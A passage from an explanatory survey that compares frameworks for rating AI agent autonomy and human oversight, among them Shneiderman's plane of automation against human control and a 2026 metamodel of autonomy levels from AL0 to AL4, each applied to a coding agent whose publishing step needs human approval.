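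The scores are less definite than the settings suggest. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that consults a person and others that work alone. Yet Dream Team has the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest, perhaps because the person is a fallback in Dream Team and the main source of input in GraphRAG. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval. Scoring the online shop's agent raises a further difficulty because its publishing system enforces the approval. An inspector who read only the agent's code could see that it asks for approval, but not that it has to wait for an answer.

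This method comes closer to answering the interdependence objection than the profile does. The full publishing request would count as an explanation for users, so it should score differently on observability from a bare request backed only by logs. But the method covers only what the developer can learn about the agent, and leaves out what the agent needs to learn from her, such as a tax rule that changed last week.

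Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, relate their own view of autonomy to these scores and add a lower level, where a person gives an assistant one specific task. They treat how far the technology changes the task itself as a separate dimension. For example, cities automated street lighting with electricity, not with robots that climbed ladders to light gas lamps. A language model might likewise explore a dataset by reading the tables directly, without drawing the charts a person would need. This dimension addresses Dekker and Woods's complaint that designers expect a machine to take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, but it doesn't describe how people and machines should cooperate on the changed job.

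### Human control and computer automation

High impact and strong oversight can go together, as they do in the online shop. Shneiderman made this combination a design goal in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He objects that one-dimensional scales make more automation look like a loss of human control, so he puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano has low automation and high human control because people want to do it themselves. A phone camera is high on both because it sets the focus and exposure automatically, but also shows the photographer a preview and lets them change the focus by touching the screen.

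His most detailed example is a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses a suitable dose and explains any limit, and a control centre monitors the devices |
| Low human control | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses the doses from sensor data, the time of day and the patient's activity |

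Even in the top right design, each decision still involves a trade-off. If the software chooses the size of the dose, the patient doesn't. Human control is high because the patient still decides when to ask for a dose. Similarly, the coding agent is in the same quarter of the plane because it controls the edits while the developer controls publication. The plane summarises many decisions at once, so a designer still needs a list of who makes each one.

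Even so, the plane shows the effect of turning off the publishing approval more clearly than a single scale does. The agent does almost the same work as before, so automation barely changes, but human control falls sharply. On a single scale, an agent doing more work and a developer having less control would both count as "higher autonomy".

The plane's weakness is that neither axis has units. If a developer approves a 4,000-line change in ten seconds, one person might say she has high control because she could have refused it, and another might say she has almost none. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need to develop objective measures for both axes.

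Later descriptions of the plane don't all use the same axes. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) keeps Shneiderman's wording. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls the second axis AI autonomy and recommends "high human control + high autonomy". That combination makes sense if autonomy means how much the software does, but it is nearly contradictory if autonomy means operating without the user's involvement, as it does in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

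Like the coactive designers, Shneiderman dislikes single scales, but he rejects their alternative. He writes that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners" and should support what people do. His practical advice still overlaps with theirs. He recommends interfaces that continuously display what matters, make actions reversible, and give feedback and progress reports. By these criteria, the full publishing request would be better than the bare one. He gives less guidance on what the software needs from the person, which is also part of interdependence.

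### Levels built from four kinds of authority

The September 2026 paper *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* combines four dimensions into levels. (A metamodel here is a general template for describing how a team develops software.) Each dimension is a kind of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into sub-tasks, starting new tasks without an outside trigger, and changing how the team works together. The levels run from AL0 to AL4 and are unrelated to Epoch AI's ratings of the same name.

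| | Carry out | Break down | Start | Change the team's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No |
| AL2, delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| AL3, proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The coding agent (author's own rating) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

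The coding agent doesn't match any of the levels. It plans its own repair, which AL2 doesn't allow, but it never starts a job by itself, which AL3 seems to require. The paper's text describes AL3 more loosely, as starting sub-tasks within the assigned work, and the agent fits that description. The mismatch comes from turning the four authorities back into a single scale. As with the four stages of processing, there are 16 possible combinations, and the five levels cover only four of them, since AL0 and AL1 differ only in whether the agent makes suggestions. A company could avoid the problem by reporting the four answers without a level.

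The answers are also the same with and without the publishing approval, because no column records whether a person must approve an action. The level descriptions partly fill this gap, since people still approve critical decisions at AL3 but only oversee the work at AL4.

The metamodel's best feature is that it assigns an agent a level for each situation instead of one permanent level. The level is a function of the task, the context and the "collaboration pattern", which specifies how the team is organised, who decides and how the members interact. In the paper's example, several agents help a person write and rank the requirements for a piece of software. The developer and quality-assurance agents are at AL1 when they only comment on another agent's draft, and at AL2 when each produces its own ranking. However, the metamodel does not yet specify the function, and the example is an illustration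 that was not run as a trial.

The collaboration pattern answers more of the interdependence objection than anything in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile. A designer could use its interaction rules to require the full publishing request, or to make the agent ask about recent tax changes before it starts. But the metamodel doesn't help her discover that either rule is necessary, which is the purpose of the coactive designers' table. Adding both rules also would not change the agent's level.
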